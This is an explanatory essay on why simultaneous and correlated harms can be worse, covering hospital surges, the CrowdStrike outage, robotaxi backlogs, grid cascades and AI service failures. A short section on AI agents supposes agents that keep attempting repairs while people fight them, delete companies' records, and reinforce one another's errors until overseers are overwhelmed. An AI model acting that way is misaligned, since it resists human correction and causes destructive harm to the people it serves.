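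Suppose regulation is a little more burdensome and gives each person only 0.6. With the correlated risk, everyone has an expected well-being of about 0.67 and would rather have the raw milk. A regulator who wants to avoid catastrophe values that risk at 4/9, or about 0.44, and so imposes the regulation against the wishes of all three. Fleurbaey considers this unjustified because, if everyone is sure to share the same outcome, the group is like one person taking a risk, and its unanimous preference should decide.

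Bovens is more sympathetic to the regulator, at least when the worst outcome is death. He suggests that inequality might matter more if the worst outcome were a ruinous medical bill. These are judgments about cases, and the arithmetic gives people who disagree no reason to change their minds.

### Equal risk and the danger of many deaths

Avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with sharing risk fairly. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved this for people whose risks are independent. Suppose Ann's and Bob's risks of dying add up to 100%, so that one death is expected. If Bob is certain to die and Ann is safe, they cannot both die. If Bob has an 80% risk and Ann 20%, the chance that both die is 16%. If each has a 50% risk, it is 25%. Two deaths become more likely as the risks become more equal, so an official determined to avoid two deaths would have to choose the case in which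 Bob is certain to die.

Keeney concluded that anyone who prefers people to face equal risks must also prefer a chance of many deaths to a certain loss of fewer, if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a serious problem for catastrophe aversion as a general principle, because few people would think it better to choose one person to die than to let two people share the risk.

However, the effect is small in large groups. If n people share one expected death equally and independently, the variance in the number of deaths is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 with 20 people and never exceeds 1. For the fleet of 1,000 AI agents with a shared flaw, the variance is about 1,000. Real catastrophes usually happen because one cause threatens many people at once, which Keeney's assumption of independence excludes. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018), Bernard,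 Rheinberger and Treich therefore describe Keeney's result as having limited relevance to catastrophes, and they work out when the conflict persists for risks that depend on each other.

The two fleets put each potential victim at the same individual risk, so removing the shared flaw would make 1,000 simultaneous deaths far less likely without treating anyone less fairly beforehand. It would reduce only equality of outcomes, because it would be more common for one person to die while the others lived.

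Schelling's family had reason to want that kind of equality, because flying together made it unlikely that some of them would be left grieving for the others. But this reason for accepting concentrated risk depends on how the deaths affect survivors, so it doesn't extend to 1,000 strangers in different towns. Each of them would leave behind about as many grieving relatives whether or not the others died on the same day.

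### When a disaster destroys a whole community

Extra weight seems most reasonable when a disaster leaves too few people to carry on. In an example from Stefánsson, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. The choice is between one certain death and an even chance that both die or both live. A dislike of unequal outcomes would favour the even chance, because Ann and Bob would share the same fate. But most people would surely rather keep one doctor alive, because the villagers would have no medical care if both died. If Ann and Bob were retired visitors, the village would not have this reason to prefer one certain death.

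In 1972, a coal company's dam collapsed above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood killed 125 people and left most of the valley's 5,000 residents homeless. The sociologist Kai Erikson studied the survivors and argued that they suffered from losing their community as well as from the flood itself, because the neighbours who might have helped them recover were homeless or grieving too. An analyst could count this additional harm to survivors without giving the 125 deaths themselves more weight.

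Human extinction is different because it would leave no survivors to suffer. Fleurbaey suggests that avoiding catastrophe appeals to people only because they worry that one generation's death would prevent later ones from existing. If an evaluation already includes those later generations, he sees no need for a separate penalty.

For example, suppose 1,000 people live on an island and 10,000 more will be born there over the coming centuries. If a disaster kills 900, the remaining 100 may be able to rebuild the population. If it kills all 1,000, none of the 10,000 will be born. The last 100 deaths then cause a far greater loss than the first 900, even though every life has the same weight. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people never come to exist. But if it is, the loss rises steeply near the point where recovery becomes impossible. The N^g formula describes this poorly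 because it raises the weight of each additional death smoothly. An accident that kills 1,000 people in a country of millions is far from that point.

Richard Posner, an American judge, tried to reflect the horror of extinction by raising the value of each life. He valued 12 billion lives at $28 million each, which put the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. Posner's value is 3.5 times as high, a multiple with no obvious basis. His calculation also omits everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that such a total is much too small.

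Some people will feel that a community or a language also has value of its own, beyond what it does for its members. On that view, the deaths of the last 200 speakers of a language would be worse than the deaths of 200 people elsewhere, even if nobody alive missed the language. They would be worse because these speakers are the last, and it would be equally bad if they died one by one over 50 years without teaching anyone else. Dying together matters only because it takes away the 50 years in which they could have taught others.

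## When emergency response and repair run out of capacity

Even if simultaneous deaths deserve no extra weight in themselves, harms that happen at once can lead to more deaths, because doctors who are busy with some victims cannot treat the others. Ambulance crews, hospitals and repair teams can each handle only so many cases a day. When cases arrive faster than that, many injuries and faults get worse while people wait.

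### A queue of 1,000 cases

Suppose repair crews can fix 100 cases a day. If 1,000 cases arrive over 20 days, at 50 a day, the crews fix each one the day it arrives. If all 1,000 arrive on one morning, the crews need ten days, and the average case waits about five. If each day of waiting adds a tenth of a case's original harm, total harm rises by about half.

More generally, if N cases arrive at once, crews fix c of them a day, and each day of waiting adds a fraction d of the original harm, then

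extra harm = N × N/(2c) × d

If the original harm of one case counts as one unit, waiting adds 500 units of harm when there are 1,000 cases and 2,000 units when there are 2,000 cases. The extra harm quadruples because there are twice as many cases and each waits twice as long on average.

This assumes that the crews have nothing else to do. If ordinary cases keep arriving, only the spare capacity reduces the backlog.

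| Ordinary cases per day | Days to clear the backlog | Extra harm (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 500 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 100 | 5,000 |

A service that handles 90 ordinary cases a day looks efficient because its crews are rarely idle, but a sudden surge causes ten times as much extra harm there as it would if the crews had no ordinary cases.

### Treating the most urgent first

Crews can reduce the extra harm through triage, handling the most urgent cases first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases worsen by 40% of the original harm a day and the other 800 by 2.5%, so the average is still 10%. If the crews take cases in random order, waiting adds 500 units of harm, as before. If they take the 200 urgent cases first, those wait one day on average and the others six, so waiting adds only 200 units.

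Triage helps less when crews can't reach every urgent patient in time. Suppose crews can treat 100 patients a day, and 200 out of 1,000 patients will die unless treated within a day. If 50 patients arrived each day, about ten would be urgent, and the crews could save them all. If all 1,000 arrive at once, crews using triage can save 100 urgent patients, but the other 100 die. Without triage, only about 20 of the first 100 patients treated would be urgent, and about 180 would die.

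*How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (2005) estimates how many critical patients an hour one large American trauma centre could take before its standard of care declined. The researchers built a computer model of the hospital's disaster plan and tested it with simulated casualties, based on 223 patients whom an Israeli hospital had treated after 22 bombings. The limit was 4.6 critical patients an hour, and putting the whole disaster plan into effect raised it to 7.1. Sending too many lightly injured people for critical care lowered the limit to 3.8 if they made up half of the patients sent and to 2.7 if they made up three-quarters.

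This hospital could therefore give 46 critical patients good care over ten hours, but not in one hour. The model measures quality of care but does not predict how many patients would die.

*A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity* (Lennquist Montán, Örtenwall and colleagues, 2022) describes six exercises at three Swedish hospitals, each simulating a disaster designed to exceed the hospital's capacity. Staff worked in real time with cards that described real patients' injuries, and the organisers recorded who would have died for lack of treatment. Severely injured patients came in waves as ambulances returned from the scene, and at the peaks some would have died waiting, even at a hospital that could put 16 trauma teams to work at once. Less urgent patients also waited, but none would have died as a result. The researchers recommended dividing severely injured patients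 among several hospitals.

### Deaths in crowded hospitals

Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, studied 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They measured each hospital's strain in each month by comparing its number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity, with its pre-pandemic number of beds. They then compared the odds of dying or leaving for end-of-life care in the more strained hospital-months with the odds in the less strained half, adjusting for known differences in risk between patients.

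| Strain on the hospital that month | Odds compared with the less strained half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 |

Doubling the odds of death doesn't quite double the risk. If 15% of patients would have died in a quiet month, about 26% would die in the most strained months. Kadri and colleagues estimated that strain may have caused 5,868 (23%) of the 25,344 deaths (95% confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171).

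We would expect this steady increase if care got worse as hospitals filled up. But patients weren't randomly assigned to busy or quiet hospitals, and those who came during a surge may have been sicker in ways the data missed. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* gives some reason to suspect this. The adjusted risk of death rose during a winter surge and fell afterwards, but patients also seemed more severely ill when they first sought care.

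ACP Hospitalist (2024) describes similar results from 620 hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021, when strain on hospitals may have caused about one in five deaths. Doctors had treated COVID-19 for more than a year by then, so unfamiliarity with the disease is unlikely to explain the pattern.

The effect was narrower in Canada. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* examined hospitals in Ontario and Alberta and found that COVID-19 patients were more likely to die during surges, but patients with five other conditions were not. A general shortage should have harmed both groups. Hospitals may have protected the other patients, or the shortage may have affected only what COVID-19 patients needed.

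Small groups of patients who arrive together may not exceed a hospital's capacity. *Simultaneous Casualty Admissions* (Teuben, Mand and colleagues, 2021) covers 132,382 seriously injured patients in Germany, including 4,462 who reached the same hospital within an hour of another such patient. The patients in these pairs waited about two minutes longer for a CT scan, but 11.4% of them died, very close to the 11.5% predicted from their injuries and other risks. The researchers excluded larger groups, which would have tested hospitals' capacity more severely.

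The number of patients matters less than how far it exceeds what the hospital can handle. *Trauma Surge Index* (Jenkins, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) found no extra deaths in American and Canadian hospitals when using an established definition of a mass-casualty event. After accounting instead for each hospital's usual number of patients and the severity of their injuries, it found that the odds of death were about twice as high in high-surge periods as in low-surge periods.

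Hospitals can also expand their capacity quickly. *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response* (McLean, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes the aftermath of a 2019 shooting in Texas, when 14 patients reached one trauma centre within about 35 minutes. The operating rooms were nearly empty because it was a Saturday, and 132 extra staff came in. Of the 15 patients the centre eventually received, 14 survived the first day.

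### Repairing 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike makes security software for large organisations. On 19 July 2024, it sent out an update with 21 data fields to software that expected 20, and the mismatch crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total.

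According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that technicians needed direct access to each crashed machine and could not repair it over the internet. Microsoft released a tool that automated the repair steps, but someone still had to start each machine from a USB stick or something similar.

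CrowdStrike introduced faster, automated repair methods on 22 July. The number of Windows machines connected to its service had returned to over 97% of the earlier level by 24 July and to about 99%, which is within normal variation, by 29 July. Since these figures include machines that never crashed, the share of crashed machines back in use must have been lower.

Tully and colleagues checked whether online services at 2,232 US hospitals were responding and found disruptions at 759. About 58% of the outages they timed ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days. The affected services included patient records and fetal monitoring, but the researchers did not measure harm to patients.

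Delta Air Lines had a particularly long repair queue. Its chief executive said in an interview that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (OPB, *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024). If each reset took 15 minutes, 200 technicians working ten hours a day would need five days. About three technicians could do the same repairs if they were spread over a year.

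Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue* reports $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in other costs, such as customers' expenses, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. The net loss is the $500 million that the chief executive gave. Nobody has separated the cost of waiting for repairs from the cost of the crash itself, but Delta would surely have cancelled far fewer flights if it could have restarted its servers within an hour.

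### Robotaxis waiting for help

A queue can form even when the machines are working as designed. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

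SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo was also slow to answer calls from emergency services, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

Waymo would not tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so this example of how fast such a queue can grow uses made-up numbers. Suppose the workers can answer 600 requests an hour, and each of 1,500 cars normally sends one every five hours. That makes 300 requests an hour, half of what the workers can handle. If a blackout makes each car send one request an hour, 1,500 arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 900 an hour. After two hours, 1,800 requests are waiting, so a car that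 asks for help then waits three hours for an answer.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some stalled cars were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote help system treats each car independently.

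On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and passengers had trouble reaching anyone. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected (Reuters, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger stuck on an elevated ring road whose repeated calls to customer service went unanswered and whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped robotaxis.

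Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. If so, the same fault stopped the cars and prevented remote staff from moving them.

Operators can keep queues short by having fewer cars on the road when trouble is likely. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused the service that morning.

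### When the responders are copies of the same model

AI agents could relieve many of these shortages, since a company can start extra agents far faster than it can train extra staff. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses software engineer Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first when software fails and call a person only when they can't solve the problem.

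Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that agents will one day face a fault they cannot handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed. They might also have to fight agents still attempting repairs.

The risk is greater if the responders run on the model that caused the failures, because one flaw can both create the backlog and reduce the capacity to clear it. Suppose AI agents do 80 of the 100 daily repairs in the earlier example, and people do the other 20. If a flaw in the model causes 1,000 cases and also disables the repair agents, the people need 50 days to fix them all. The average wait rises from five days to 25, and total harm rises from 1.5 to 3.5 times the original harm.

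Agents that keep working but make mistakes could be worse than agents that stop. Suppose each failed repair leaves the old case unsolved and creates a new one. If 50 of the agents' 80 daily repairs fail, the agents solve 30 cases and add 50, a net increase of 20. People's 20 daily repairs only offset that increase, so the backlog never shrinks. Shutting down the model would prevent further damage, but it would also remove the agents whose repairs succeed.

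A company could use another vendor's model for repairs, but the trials by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this would only partly solve the problem. Keeping enough trained people on call is a more dependable safeguard, but they would have little to do in an ordinary week, so a company may be tempted to let them go to save money.

### When no queue forms

Some harms are no worse when responders are overloaded. If the shared flaw in the fleet of 1,000 agents kills every victim instantly, a shortage of hospital beds makes no difference to them. A repair backlog also doesn't matter if the errors are too trivial for anyone to correct.

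Distance between the victims can also prevent a queue for help. If 1,000 agents each injure one person in a different city, each local hospital receives only one extra patient. But the company that runs the model receives 1,000 reports at once, which may overwhelm its engineers.

If the agents share a flaw, the engineers may be able to correct every copy with a single repair. Suppose they take two days to write an update that resolves all 1,000 cases. Everyone's two-day wait adds 200 units of harm, instead of the 500 added when crews fix cases one by one. The wait would be no longer for a million cases. If the 1,000 cases had separate causes, the engineers would have to find and correct each cause.

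After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began updating its whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about power cuts. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled. One software change can correct such behaviour in every car, whereas 4,488 human drivers would each need retraining.

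The same repair can fix every copy only if every copy can receive it. CrowdStrike corrected its faulty update within 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download the correction. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers, but copies that others have downloaded will keep the flaw until each operator replaces them. A hurried repair can also introduce a new fault into every copy, as CrowdStrike's original update did.

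Correcting a model does not undo what its agents have already done. If they have deleted the records of 1,000 companies, an update can stop further deletions within minutes, but each company still needs someone to restore its records.

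## Lost backups and cascading failures

While a service waits to be repaired, its customers can often switch to another. They can't if the alternatives fail at the same time. The failures may also push extra work onto the services still running and make them fail too. In a cascade like this, each failure makes further failures more likely.

### Three services and a shared cause

Suppose a company can use any of three AI services to answer its customers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Customers go unanswered only when all three are down. If the services fail independently, that happens one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about half a minute a year.

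Now suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from failures that take down all three, such as a fault at a data centre they share. Engineers call these common-cause failures. All three are then down at the same time about one-thousandth of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, although each service is as reliable as before.

| Number of services | Hours a year with none working, if independent | The same, if a tenth of downtime is shared |
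|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.00009 | 8.8 |

When the services can all fail from a shared cause, adding a second one still removes about 90% of the time without an answer, but a third removes only about 40 more minutes and a fourth almost nothing. To reduce that time further, the company has to deal with the shared cause.

Whether the outages matter can depend on their timing alone. The three services are down for a total of about 263 hours a year. Customers always get an answer if the outages never overlap, but get none for 88 of those hours if the outages always coincide.

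A backup also needs enough spare capacity. If three services each normally run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its customers and run at 90%. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180%.

### Why a grid that survives one failure may not survive two

Operators must run electricity grids with enough backup that the loss of any one component, such as a line or a transformer, does not start a cascade of failures. Engineers call this rule N-1 security, because a grid with N components must still work with one fewer. But Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* that cascading blackouts typically begin when several components fail almost simultaneously, which the rule does not cover.

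If two lines fail a day apart, operators have time to adjust the grid after the first failure, so it has to withstand only one loss at a time. It may not withstand losing both lines in the same minute.

Planners must now consider multiple failures too, but there are too many combinations to check. Clarfeld and colleagues' model of the Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form about 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion groups of three. In the model, if both members fail, 540 of the pairs cause a blackout that leaves at least 5% of demand unmet. The members of these pairs tend to be much closer together than those of harmless pairs, so a single storm or attack is more likely to hit both. In 2013, for example, attackers shot 17 transformers at one Californian substation.

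Shared causes also make larger groups of simultaneous failures more important. If each line has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day and failures are independent, the chance that a particular pair fails together is one in a million, and for a particular group of three it is one in a billion. If a tenth of failures come from a cause that all three lines share, both chances rise to about 1 in 10,000. Earlier analysts assumed independence and found that groups of three added almost nothing to the risk. Clarfeld and colleagues found that as nearby failures become more correlated, the total risk rises and groups of three account for a larger share of it.

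### How overloads spread

Ten servers share 700 requests a second equally, so each handles 70. The weakest can handle up to 85, the next 90, and so on up to 130. If any one of them fails, the other nine handle about 78 each and no others fail. But if the two strongest fail at once, the rest soon fail too.

| Servers still working | Requests for each | What fails next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5 | The server with a limit of 85 |
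| 7 | 100 | The servers with limits of 90 and 95 |
| 5 | 140 | All five |

At first, the ten servers could together handle over 50% more requests than they received. If the same two had failed a week apart, with a repair in between, the others would have answered every request.

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai simulated overloads in much larger networks. In their model, every pair of nodes (for example, power stations) exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths through it, and its capacity is its normal load plus a fixed percentage. When a node fails, its traffic takes other paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and this repeats until no node is overloaded.

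In a network of 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, losing one of the busiest nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Losing a random node rarely did much, because most nodes carried little traffic. In networks where every node had three links, losing a busy node caused no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. The danger therefore depends on both how many parts fail and what share of the traffic they carry.

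### Cascades as chains of descendants

A simpler model ignores which components are connected. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, treat failures like members of a family tree. Each failure causes r more on average, each of those causes another r, and so on. If r is below 1, the average number of failures that follow from one, including the original, is

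1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

This comes to 2 failures if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the cascade may continue until everything has failed. Dobson and colleagues assume that r rises with the load on the system, because heavily loaded components have less room for extra work.

If r stays the same, 100 simultaneous failures do no more damage in this model than 100 separate ones. With an r of 0.5, the average total is 200 failures in both cases. Simultaneous failures do more damage only if they raise r, as they do for the ten servers, where each server lost leaves the others closer to their limits.

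There is some evidence that r rises during real cascades. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) examines 8,864 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. It treats outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, because operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, it counts outages less than a minute apart as one stage. On average, each outage led to 0.18 more outages at first, then 0.38, then 0.52, levelling off at roughly 0.75.

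At these rates, one initial outage leads to a total of about 1.4 outages. If r were 0.75 from the beginning, the total would be 4. Dobson and Carreras conclude that measures to stop a cascade work better in its early stages.

But the records contain only the times of the outages, not their causes. A storm can bring down one line after another without any failure causing the next, which would look like a cascade with a high r. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) fits a curve to 14 years of outages, which implies that about 0.5% of cascades reach ten or more stages, compared with 3.7% during storms. Part of the rise in r may therefore come from bad weather during the longest cascades rather than from earlier failures causing later ones.

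Large cascades are rare but can account for most of the expected damage. When r is exactly 1, the probability of a cascade with m failures is roughly proportional to 1/m^1.5. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, cascades with 100 to 1,000 failures cause about three times as much expected damage as those with 10 to 100. Dobson and colleagues think this may underestimate the damage from large blackouts, because their indirect costs can be very high.

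### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this kind of mutual dependence. Each station needs one particular computer and each computer needs one particular station, while the links within each network are random. The cascade goes as follows:

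1. Some stations fail, and so do the computers that depend on them.
2. The failures cut some other stations off from the main part of the power network. These stop working, and their computers stop too.
3. The computer network has different links, so these losses cut off a different set of computers. The stations that depend on them stop.
4. The new losses break up the power network further, and the process repeats until no more nodes are cut off.

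If each node has four links on average, a power network without this dependence still has about 53% of its stations working after 40% fail at random. When two networks depend on each other, the working share falls from 60% after the initial failures to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the next four stages, and almost nothing works after about 15 stages.

The collapse is also abrupt. If 38% of the stations fail initially, about 37% of the system survives the cascade. The tipping point is between 38% and 39%, and beyond it almost none of the system survives.

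If 20% of the stations in such a system fail, about 29% of the system stops working. Two such failures with complete repairs in between would each stop about 29% of the system, but if both happened at once, the whole system would stop.

These numbers depend on the assumption that a node stops as soon as its partner does. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work without a partner in the other network. With enough independent nodes, the sudden collapse became a gradual decline. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that any dependence made the collapse abrupt in networks laid out as square grids, where each node is linked only to its neighbours. A single grid could lose about 41% of its nodes before it fell apart, while two fully dependent grids could lose only about 17%.

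More realistic models of electricity give the opposite result. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated how power flows through the Polish grid after 5% of its nodes fail. In their simulation, the communication network could detect overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand before the lines failed. Connecting more of the grid to this network made blackouts smaller, even when local power cuts could disable communication equipment. Connections made blackouts worse only if a failure of communication equipment immediately shut down the power equipment it served, a design they consider unrealistic. Batteries and other independent backups help to prevent such shutdowns.

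### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that the blackout had multiple causes and that the cascade spread through excessive voltage.

Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. But many of them had been helping hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose for the stations that remained.

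| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three disconnections removed 2,010 MW of generation. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, together almost 16 times the generation removed. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

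The grid had safeguards, but they were too slow or suited to a different problem. Spanish operators had to connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Many renewable plants were not set to respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

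The last defence was to cut off customers automatically, which can restore the balance when there is too little generation. The system did this in both countries, but it could not bring down the voltage. If the disconnections had been several minutes apart instead of seconds, operators might have had time to connect more reactors before the next one.

Motter and Lai cite the blackout in the western United States on 10 August 1996 as a cascade of overloads, in which each loss pushes more power onto the remaining components. In Spain, by contrast, the voltage rose partly because transmission lines were carrying too little power. Dobson and colleagues' advice to keep r low by limiting loads addresses overloads, but it would not have solved Spain's voltage problem and might have made it worse. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, so a record of earlier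 blackouts would not have shown engineers how this one would spread.

### A week of outages in November 2026

Backups can also disappear by coincidence. In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had serious computer failures within a week. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, lists most of them:

- On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service went down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes.
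- On Friday, a router problem at an FAA site in Arkansas disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights.
- On Monday, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use. The outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.
- On Tuesday, a classified network at the US National Security Agency failed.

JPMorgan Chase customers also had trouble on the Monday, which the bank blamed on a software bug. Officials ruled out cyberattacks, and the organisations gave separate technical explanations, though Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that people online quickly suspected AI agents.

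Walker's figures are consistent with outages clustering by chance. Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in seven days, the most in any week for a year. Yet the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If five major outages a month happen at random times, about one week in nine will have three or more.

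The same reasoning applies to anyone who relies on many services. If 20 services are each independently down 1% of the time, at least two are down at once for about 148 hours a year. Most of these overlaps do no harm, but some will involve a service and its substitute. A traveller whose flight is cancelled may need email to rebook and a bank card to pay for a hotel. When failures are independent, any three particular services are very unlikely to fail together, but some combination that a person needs still can.

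The outages may still have had a common cause. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that companies were repairing security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models had found thousands of such flaws in a few months, and hurried repairs can introduce new faults. Those faults could make outages more frequent everywhere without one causing another. The low monthly count is evidence against a large effect, though one month is too short to be sure.

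At least one of the outages seems to have involved a cascade. Microsoft blamed a bug together with increased traffic and reduced capacity, and Walker describes servers becoming overwhelmed during recovery. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, compared this to a broken traffic light, where cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is jammed. Fong-Jones said that this kind of failure had existed for decades and had nothing to do with AI writing code.

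### Cascades among AI services and agents

The same overload could happen among companies that provide AI models. For example, three providers might handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, each with a quarter more capacity than it normally needs. If the smallest fails, the other two can take over all its requests. If the largest fails, its customers need four times the spare capacity that the other two have. Customers who switch automatically could then overload the remaining providers, even though each customer had sensibly arranged a backup.

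Agents can pass on errors as well as extra work. In a 2025 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list cascading reliability failures as a separate danger from "monoculture collapse". One agent makes a mistake, others rely on the result, and the mistake spreads and grows. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. An agent that reviews another's work may therefore be a poor backup.

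Dobson's model shows why independent checks matter. Suppose each agent sends its work to three others, and each recipient catches 80% of the errors it receives. Each error then causes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 more on average, so a single initial error leads to a total of about 2.5, including itself. If a shared blind spot lowers the catch rate to 60%, each error causes 1.2 more on average, and the total reaches about 32 after ten rounds and is still rising.

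These catch rates are invented, and the 2025 report explains how to look for cascades but doesn't measure how common they are. The best evidence so far comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues' trials with pairs of agents and from the Hugging Face incident. Both are narrower cases, and neither shows how far an error would spread among agents doing ordinary work for many companies.

Errors that cross between companies may be especially hard to stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. A company can shut down all the agents in a system it runs alone, but if its agents have passed a mistake to a supplier's agents, it depends on the supplier to stop those. Reid and colleagues warn that human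 overseers may become overloaded before they can intervene, but acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail.

Korkali and colleagues' simulations, which are of power grids, not AI, suggest one way to limit the damage. A hospital might use an AI model to spot problems in its equipment but keep the equipment able to run without the model. If the model fails, the hospital loses some warnings but can still treat patients. If the equipment stops whenever the model does, every hospital with the same arrangement could have to stop treating patients at the same time, and none of them could take the others' patients.

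## Why economic losses grow faster than the damage

Economists divide the cost of a disaster into direct and indirect losses. The direct loss is the cost of repairing or replacing what the disaster damaged. The indirect loss is the production lost afterwards, both at damaged businesses and at undamaged ones that lack power, supplies or customers.

The indirect loss depends on how long repairs take. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System* (Hallegatte, 2006) gives the example of a destroyed factory worth $1 million. If the owner could rebuild it immediately, the loss would be $1 million. If the owner has to wait a year, the loss also includes a year of production. So if large disasters take longer to repair than small ones, total losses will grow faster than the damage.

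### A model of Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina

*An adaptive regional input-output model* (Hallegatte, 2008) simulates the recovery of Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The model starts from an input-output table, which lists how much each sector, such as farming or construction, buys from every other sector. Hallegatte added limits on how much each sector can produce and let businesses adapt to shortages.

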